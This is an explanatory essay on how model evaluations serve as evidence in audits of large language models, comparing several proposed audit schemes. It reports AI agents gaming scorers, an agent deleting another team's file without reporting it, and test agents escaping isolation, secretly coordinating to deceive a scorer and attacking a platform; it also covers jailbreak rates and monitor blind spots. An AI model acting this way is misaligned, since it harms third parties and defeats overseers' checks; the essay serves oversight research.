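# Performance evaluations in audits of large language models

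## How does auditing a language model differ from evaluating one?

An audit of a large language model is an independent examination of whether the model, or the company that builds it, meets stated requirements. It ends in a reported conclusion that outsiders can rely on. A performance evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do, how reliably it does it, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. People confuse the two partly because auditors use evaluation results as evidence for their conclusions.

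A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets the weights by training the network on an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Few people use the model alone. Most use a system, which combines the model with standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as a web browser. An agent is a system that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. An application is a product for a particular purpose, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's note-taker, often built on the developer's system by a different company. Test results for one of these may not hold for another. A filter may block an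 answer that the model alone would give, and an application may give the model customer records that were not included in any test.

### Kinds of performance evaluation

The simplest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, including astronomy and professional law. The score is the percentage the model gets right. Anyone can repeat the test cheaply and use it to compare models, but the score is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a piece of work.

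Testers use agent tasks for this. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of the hardest, a "cyber range" called Zero Energy, which is a practice network where testers can stage attacks without harming anyone. The institute, a UK government body, modelled it on a well-defended company network and planted no way in, so the model had to find and exploit a route by itself. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, failed every one. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability rather than what a member of the public could get out of the product.

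In red-teaming, people make open-ended attempts to get a model to misbehave, and the testers count how often they succeed. In spring 2025 the institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 anonymous models, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, or roughly one in 29. Such contests can reveal failures that no test designer had thought of, but the success rate depends on who takes part and how hard they try.

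Some tests measure people's performance instead of a model's. To learn whether a model helps people do dangerous work, researchers compare a group that has the model with a group that has only the usual resources. In an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with the internet and GPT-4. The groups with GPT-4 did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have a newer model by the time one is finished.

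Testers of safeguards assume that a model has a dangerous ability and check whether the defences around it hold. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes one for chemical weapons. The company sends each of 54 models a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Real attackers can try more than once, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The company also runs public red-teaming contests to collect new attacks for its tests, so red-teaming and safeguard testing overlap.

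### The parts of an audit

The familiar template is the audit of a company's accounts. It has a subject (the accounts for a given year) and criteria (the accounting standards). The auditor, who must be independent of the company, gathers evidence such as invoices and bank confirmations, then reports a conclusion in a signed opinion that investors read.

An audit in AI has the same five parts. The subject may be one model, one application or the way a developer runs its whole safety programme, and under some schemes each would have a separate audit. The auditor judges the evidence against criteria, which may be a law, standard, threshold or company commitment. Evaluation results can be part of that evidence, along with training records, incident logs and staff interviews. The auditor is normally a third party, meaning a person or body that neither built the system nor is buying it. The conclusion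 gives its readers some degree of assurance, meaning the confidence they are entitled to place in it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also require an audit to rest on deep, secure access to non-public information. Their proposal concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, those no more than a year behind the state of the art. They divide the auditor's work into verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training), and evaluation, which means assessing systems and practices against standards. They use "evaluation" more broadly than most testers do, to include the study of organisations. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, because an auditor who takes much of what the company says on trust can support only a weaker conclusion than one who has looked for deception.

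Three related activities lack some of these parts or add to them. In an internal review, the model is checked by the developer's own staff, who know it best but work for a company that wants to release it. In an outside evaluation, a third party runs tests and reports the results without judging compliance, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy. In certification, a certifying body attests that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually based on an audit and for a limited time. A certifier must decide whether to grant the certificate, while an audit can be done well and still end with a long list of failures.

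Many writers use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats "third-party assessment" as a family of closely related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify. Developers who signed a White House accord in 2026 promised to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", as if the two were interchangeable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "embedded third-party evaluators" inside AI companies. According to the passage quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), these evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is an auditor's job. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and draws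 on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

A report's title is a poor guide to whether it is an audit, so it is safer to look for the five parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a borderline case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, had deep access to Anthropic and published its conclusions about risk. But it asked how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, which is a question of degree. Such a question becomes an audit question once somebody sets the level that matters.

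### From a cheating rate to an audit finding

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, and its table of how often agents cheat drew the most attention. The company defines cheating, or "reward hacking", as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case Faisal described, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

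The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. These scores are useful for choosing a model, but they are not yet audit findings.

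First, the table has no criterion for how much cheating is too much. If a developer had committed to its agents cheating in no more than 5% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, would seem to pass. But its confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test cannot establish whether the model's true rate is above or below 5%. An auditor would have to ask for more runs or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

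The commitment would also have to define cheating, and evaluators disagree on the definition. The AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the set scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan, but not the institute, might count an agent as cheating if it reaches its goal in a self-defeating way without breaking any stated rule. The institute uses an automated monitor to read the records of each run, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its cheating figures represent what its current tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

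Auditors also have to state which model version, configuration and period a finding covers, because customers may use the same model with different instructions, different tools and tighter permissions than the testers gave it. They have to state which property they tested too, since a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model is safe in general. The ranking changes on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and Google's newest models are among the strongest on that test.

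Audits and evaluations also differ in access. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but only the developer's records could show whether the model was trained on very similar tasks. An auditor would want those records, along with the developer's own test results and its logs of cheating in real use. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly what the test conditions were, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

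Judgement is harder to specify. Since the score is a share of runs, a run in which the agent destroys another team's file counts the same as one in which it takes a harmless shortcut. An auditor has to decide which departures are serious enough to matter to the people relying on the report, so a model with a departure rate of 3% could fail while one with a rate of 6% passes.

Finally, an audit adds an auditor who is accountable for its conclusion. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It vouches for its measurements, while an auditor vouches for a statement about the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues want governments to enforce consequences when such statements are negligent or misleading. In the finished finding, the auditor might state that from September to November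 2026, in the configuration sold to business customers, the developer could not show that its agent met the 5% commitment, and that two of the cheating runs destroyed other people's data. The tracker's percentage would be part of the evidence for this finding.

### Why test scores are no longer enough

Most public data on the safety of AI models still comes from tests run by their developers, who have an interest in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. They also mention groupthink, which can affect even well-meaning teams. Independent testing addresses some of these problems, but it cannot cover models that a company uses only internally or show how the company makes its decisions.

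An incident in July 2026 showed the second gap. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A cheating score is evidence of how likely the agents were to try this, but finding out whether the test environment was secure and whether anyone was watching it requires examining the company. In September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators to examine serious incidents and companies' training, deployment and oversight practices as well as their AI systems.

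Governments want audits partly because most of them struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists to examine every new model. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should set baseline standards and supervise private auditors instead of doing all the work. A ministry that buys AI services could then rely on a shared audit, much as buyers of cloud computing came to rely on standard assurance reports. Insurers also lack good information about AI, and some have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. In the United States, state and federal lawmakers have proposed their own versions of third-party assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people still disagree about which risks matter most.

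Developers want a public accountability that publishing more scores cannot give them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot release all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR is to publish its own conclusions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI has set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including one that would give the company time to fix problems before the findings appear. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found widespread doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators.

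Those doubts matter more for an audit than for a published benchmark. Anyone can download the tracker's data and dispute it. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, so readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment.

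## Where do evaluation results enter the proposed audit schemes?

Proposals for auditing language models use test results in different ways. In some, the auditor runs the tests. In others, the developer runs them and the auditor checks the work, or an AI agent runs them and people must decide how far to trust it. Four schemes published between 2023 and 2026 show the range.

### A scheme with three layers

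In 2023 Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi proposed auditing language models in three layers. Earlier AI audits had mostly dealt with systems built for one job, such as screening job applicants or helping with medical diagnosis, and an auditor could test each system against the rules for that job. With a language model, one company trains it and many others adapt it for different jobs, and the first company may know little about how they use it.

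The four researchers drew on three traditions for their scheme. IT auditors examine how a company develops software and manages its quality. Computer scientists test models to measure their properties. Product certifiers check that consumer goods are safe and legal before they go on sale. The scheme has a layer for each tradition: a governance audit of the developer, a model audit after initial training but before anyone adapts the model for use, and an application audit of each product built on the model.

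This design is based on seven claims about language models. An auditor who checks only for compliance will miss too much, because in 2023 there were few settled standards and no one sector's rules cover everything a general model can do. The auditor must come from outside the company, since internal auditors may collude with their colleagues, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. Developers still have to cooperate, because they have the expertise and resources needed for testing. Audits must cover the organisation as well as the technology. The methods for testing technology need substantial changes, because auditors developed them for systems with a fixed function. Audits of the model itself will be important for finding its limitations and warning the companies that build on it. Monitoring has to continue after release, because earlier tests cannot capture every risk.

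In a governance audit, the auditor reviews the developer's management structures, creates a dated record of how the developer designed, trained and tested the model, and maps who is responsible if something fails. Test results are part of this record, and the auditor can use them to see what the developer knew and when. Mökander and colleagues use image recognition to show why this matters. Researchers had found that commercial systems identified the gender of darker-skinned women less accurately than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies then quickly improved their systems. That speed suggests that the fault lay in how the companies managed risk rather than in the limits of the technology. The full governance report goes to the developer's managers and directors and usually stays private, though regulators and companies building on the model may receive parts of it.

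In a model audit, the auditor runs tests. Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to choose characteristics that bear on social and ethical risks, that carry over to the products built on the model, and that existing methods can measure. They gave four examples:

- Performance is how well the model does on a range of tasks. They suggested collections of language tasks such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench.
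- Robustness is how well it copes with unexpected or hostile input. A benchmark called AdvGLUE measures this with adversarial attacks on several kinds of task.
- Information security is how hard it is to extract training data from the model. A metric called exposure estimates how far the model has memorised rare sequences, but the auditor needs the training text to calculate it.
- Truthfulness is how often the model avoids falsehoods. TruthfulQA tests it with 817 questions from 38 domains, including healthcare and politics.

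Some of these benchmarks are now far too easy for the leading models, but the scheme works just as well with newer ones. A harder problem is how to test a model that has no fixed purpose. The auditor can examine properties that don't depend on use, such as gaps in the training data, or test the model on many likely uses and combine the scores. Mökander and colleagues expected the second approach to be more useful for assessing performance. But someone must then decide how much each use counts, and a model that is strong at programming and weak on health could look good or bad depending on the weights. The model audit produces an account of the model's limitations. The developer uses this account to retrain the model and set licence terms, and other companies use it to decide what they can safely build.

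In an application audit, the auditor first checks that the product's purpose is legal and fits the developer's intended uses for the model, then studies the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment, before and after launch. If the effects are unacceptable, the company must redesign or withdraw the product. Mökander and colleagues wanted the results to be public, at least in summary.

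To see how the layers connect, suppose that a model answers 80% of the questions in a test truthfully but only 60% of those about health. The model auditor reports the weakness, and the developer adds it to the model card, a published summary of what the model can and cannot do. A hospital then uses the model to build an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. The application auditor reads the model card and asks what the hospital did about the weakness. If the hospital restricted the assistant to answering from an approved drug reference, the auditor has to test the assistant afresh, because the 60% was measured without that reference.

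After launch, the hospital finds in its logs that the assistant still sometimes gives the wrong dose for children. It sends the logs to the developer, which should use them to improve the model and correct the card. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has a procedure for handling such reports and whether anyone followed it. These steps would have been needed even if the model had scored higher at the start, because a model that does well on TruthfulQA may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

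Mökander and colleagues left open who should conduct the audits, but listed five possibilities: private firms that the developer chooses and pays, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations and an international organisation. Each has strengths and weaknesses. A private firm, for example, is under pressure to innovate but may collude with the developers it depends on for business. Different organisations could also audit different layers, since a governance audit requires knowledge of corporate management and a model audit requires technical skill.

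### Why not audit only the applications?

A critic could argue that auditing the model and its developer is wasted effort, because risk depends on context. The same violent passage may be fine in a novel and harmful in a children's tutoring app. Countries define unlawful discrimination differently, and social groups disagree about which language is toxic. A developer that filters toxic language out of a model may also suppress writing by or about marginalised groups. On this view, auditors should wait to test finished products, whose purpose and users are known.

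Mökander and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and they leave discrimination and toxic language mainly to application audits, where the auditor can judge them in context. But they reply that the critic offers a false choice, because auditors can work at several points in a supply chain. Some risks are easier to address at the source. For example, a bank that rents access to a model cannot repair its training data, but the developer can. Developers are also responsible for guarding against foreseeable risks at the stages they control.

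Brundage and colleagues add that an improvement to the underlying model benefits many products at once. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

The best reason to reject the application-only view is that some dangerous uses of a model never become applications. Developers use some of their models only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so an audit limited to products would not have covered them.

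The critic still has a point about priorities, because Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be obligatory for all developers but application audits to be more selective. They also say that some harms show up properly only in applications. A company might therefore not have to undergo the audit most likely to find those harms.

### From the model to the whole company

Brundage and colleagues treat the company as a whole as the most important thing to audit. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

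- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customer data
- harmful social effects of people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

To check the list, they reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI went wrong. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that caused no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is reasonable evidence that the list fits the incidents recorded so far, but weaker evidence that it covers future harms. The list deliberately omits slow changes across society, such as people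 losing skills because they rely on AI.

The argument for auditing the company rests on what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. An auditor makes this kind of error by drawing a conclusion about the whole from an unrepresentative part, so the conclusion can be wrong even when the test results are accurate.

A developer may have many models, so an auditor might find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier research model, with wider permissions, runs inside the company. The developer may also change the system around a model after the test, for instance by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. The old result may then no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

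A system's safety also can't always be inferred from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that makes a long series of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A developer may also protect its public product well but its research computers badly. At least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without its safeguards, however well those safeguards scored in tests.

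For these reasons, they want the lead auditor to examine the developer's computing hardware and governance along with its models. Records of how the company uses its hardware could reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews could reveal that staff cut corners in ways that no written policy would show.

Auditing a whole organisation is much harder than testing a model, and auditors have no standard way to combine the evidence. Brundage and colleagues call for research on a structured argument, supported by evidence, about an organisation's overall safety and security. Until one exists, two auditors could accept the same test results and weigh them very differently.

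### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. The audit covers one system and usually lasts a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions of the system through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to the system, and sees a small amount of non-public information. The auditor uses its own tests, which follow standard industry methods. It accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, including those about the company's other systems. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that appears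 only with skilled elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do.

At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, the audit takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor might repeat the company's own capability tests, which could show whether the company had reported only the favourable results. The auditor also confirms that the tested models are the ones in use, and checks most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The auditor could then conclude that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own rules for the release. The auditor must still trust that the parts it sampled are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving it, and it would probably not detect a secret model.

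AAL-3, or high assurance, would require auditors to stay for years. They could examine any model, including its weights, and any process or decision. Automated tools would continuously monitor the models' behaviour for unexplained changes, and the auditors would periodically run intensive technical studies. They would verify every important part of the safety case themselves, but would still have to assume that the monitoring tools worked and that at least one auditor was honest and competent.

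An AAL-4 audit would assume that the company might be trying to cheat. Several teams would work independently, using surprise inspections, hardware checks and logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Some testers would try to fool the verification system itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might require this level of assurance. Auditors would still have to trust well-studied cryptography and accept that someone might invent a completely new method of evasion.

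Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and elicitation methods instead of just confirming the company's, so auditors can design tests at any level. At higher levels, they also learn whether the company tested the right model, reported all the results and acted on them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain.

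In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples, but conceded that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. METR's team at Anthropic now has more access than AAL-1 assumes, but an audit's level also depends on how much the auditor verifies.

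### Should the auditor run the tests at all?

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" for algorithms in general, modelled on financial auditing. The auditor breaks a law or standard into conditions that can be checked one by one, then decides whether a system meets all of them.

An auditor can run the tests, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or check tests the company has already run, which they call indirect verification. Their procedure uses indirect verification, which is more efficient when a company has many algorithms and its own testing team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge their quality impartially.

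The procedure has five steps, and test results enter at the second:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and which parts of it the audit should cover.
2. The company submits documents, including its test results, and the auditor forms a provisional opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
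4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion and gives an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues applied this procedure to a New York City law that requires bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion. The main measurement is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If the software recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

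The arithmetic is easy to verify, but the company has to use judgement in deciding which data to include and whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. Lam and colleagues therefore wrote eight criteria for the analysis and added three on governance and three on risk assessment, although the law explicitly requires only the analysis. In their example, hiring software displays candidates over several pages. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, the auditor should ask whether the company's ratio accounts for this.

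Even a careful audit of this kind may change nothing. An employer complies with the New York law if it has had an audit done within the past year and published a summary, whatever the ratios are. Lam and colleagues, who work for a company that has sold these audits since 2022, warn that auditors currently have a commercial reason to make their audits easy to pass.

Indirect verification also suits hiring software better than frontier models. The New York rules specify what to calculate, but nobody has a formula for whether a model could help design a weapon. If a developer's testers used poor prompts and missed a dangerous ability, an auditor who watched them repeat the test would see the same reassuring result. Brundage and colleagues are right to want auditors who can design their own tests here.

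Auditors judging their own work is still a serious concern, but dividing the work between teams would partly address it. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists for some tasks, so one team could run the tests and another could decide what the results prove. Lam and colleagues also allow auditors to combine the two approaches.

### When an AI does the checking

Separating people may not help much if they all use the same AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for audits of and by AI agents. The protocol grades each audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

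The principal grade depends on who controls the auditor. It runs from 0 for a system or team that reviews its own work to 3 for an auditor appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator. The substrate grade depends on what technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, including the model family, tools, filters and hosting. The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records without being caught. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0, while a record produced inside secure hardware that proves which code was running can get 3.

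The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor who used the company's own model to read the agent's own reports would therefore get 0, even if appointed by a regulator.

The substrate grade matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and the AI checking it each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a fault only 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). This is about 5% when the correlation is 0.44 and 10% when it is perfect, in which case the second AI catches no faults that the agent missed.

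Adding AI checkers helps less when their judgments are correlated. If the correlation between them is ρ, *n* checkers are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, not conducting audits, so the figure is only a rough guide.

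The protocol has seven steps. The auditor first lists the agents and their tools, then charts who controls and pays each party, records the technology that each side uses, and gathers and grades the evidence. The fifth step is behavioural testing, which the auditor must run on technology that differs from the agent's by at least one grade. The test results receive their own grade and are added to the other evidence. A named human then decides on the opinion, because the protocol does not allow an AI to issue one. The final report includes all three independence grades.

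Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the protocol with an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders. They calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. An internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family, and relying on the provider's logs, would catch 5.9% of faults in two of the four categories and none in the other two, secret changes to the logs and covert cooperation between the agents. Hiring an outside firm that used the same model family would raise the worst-case rate only to 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different technology and the strongest records would reach 51.6%.

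These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed and that nobody has measured in real audits. Other plausible values change the 5.9% to anything from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the calculation leaves out any faults that human auditors would find on their own. The ranking is more useful than the numbers because it shows that an outside auditor can be less effective than an inside one if the outsider shares the agent's blind spots.

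The overall grade has a separate problem, because an audit can fall short of the suggested minimums and still catch more than one that meets them. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 2 in each respect for high-risk systems. The internal team that reached 51.6% falls short, with grades of 1, 3 and 3, yet an audit that just met the minimum would catch only 45.8% in the worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, call the minimums provisional, and ask auditors to publish all three grades so that readers can see where an audit is weak.

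A high grade also does not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions or whether a record is complete. An authentic log can stop halfway through a test. The auditor therefore has to state for each important record whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Where test results enter | What comes out |
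|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layered approach (2023) | The developer, the model and selected applications | The auditor tests the model, and the results inform the application and governance audits | A mostly private governance report, an account of the model's limitations, and public summaries of application audits |
| Criterion audit (2024) | One algorithmic system, against a law or standard | The company submits its own results and the auditor verifies them | A public report with a verdict on each criterion, and a certificate |
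| AI Assurance Levels (2026) | One system at AAL-1, and more of the company at each higher level | The auditor runs tests at AAL-1, can also repeat the company's at AAL-2, and would add continuous monitoring at AAL-3 | A conclusion with a stated level of assurance, in full for the board and in summary for the public |
| Independence-graded protocol (2026) | AI agents, or audits that agents carry out | The auditor runs tests at step five, using different technology from the agent's | An opinion signed by a human, with three independence grades |

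An auditor could use several of these schemes together. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their grades to be used alongside the three layers, and the grades can reveal weaknesses that an assurance level would hide. For example, in a model audit at AAL-2, an outside firm might repeat a developer's cybersecurity tests but save time by having the developer's own model read the transcripts on the developer's platform. Even after months of work and successful reproduction of the results, the firm's substrate grade would be 0. If the model overlooked a successful attack the first time, it would probably overlook it again.

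## What must an audit show, and how far can test scores show it?

An auditor has to begin with a claim that is narrow enough to check. "The model is safe" is too vague, but five narrower claims cover most of what an audit of a language model might address:

- The model stays below a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer or regulator treats as dangerous.
- A safeguard works.
- The developer's published results are accurate.
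- The developer followed its own frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
- The remaining risk is acceptable.

Test scores are the main evidence for the first claim and part of the evidence for the second and third. They contribute much less to the last two, which depend on records, interviews and judgement. All five claims came up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

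### From a threshold to a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

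Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so OpenAI uses substitute tasks. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each task in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

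OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the High threshold in biology:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
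| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column is included because OpenAI trains the model to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. In the tacit knowledge test, the two ways of counting refusals differ by the equivalent of 16 questions, enough to move Astra from below the threshold to above it.

OpenAI treated Astra as High because it passed three of the four thresholds, although the company suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful. Under the framework, this decision is a matter of "holistic judgment" rather than a formula, so an auditor would want to know how the committee weighed the test that Astra failed.

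Setting the thresholds also takes judgement. Astra scored below all four indicative thresholds for Critical biological capability. OpenAI describes three of these as difficult to set, and based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. An auditor can confirm that Astra scored 0.40 on a protein test with a threshold of 0.60, but biologists would have to judge whether 0.60 is the right threshold.

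In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI decided in early August that it could not rule out Critical capability, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra later scored 100% on a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

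The company therefore tested Astra on newer flaws and had it attack real software while experts supervised without helping. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on its own fully hardened targets.

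Irregular's result shows only that the model failed in one set of tests, so it doesn't contradict the browser attack, which shows what the model can do. But the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI had to use judgement to extrapolate from a browser and an operating system to "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

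### An invented example: is the model below 20%?

In this invented example, a developer promises to add safeguards unless a model's true success rate on a certain class of dangerous tasks is below 20%. The true rate is the share of all tasks in that class that the model would solve under the test conditions. Testers give it 50 of these tasks, and it solves 4, or 8%.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 50 runs from about 2% to 19%. The whole interval is below 20%, so the result supports the developer's claim, though only just. A model with a true rate of 20% would solve 4 or fewer of the 50 tasks only about 2% of the time.

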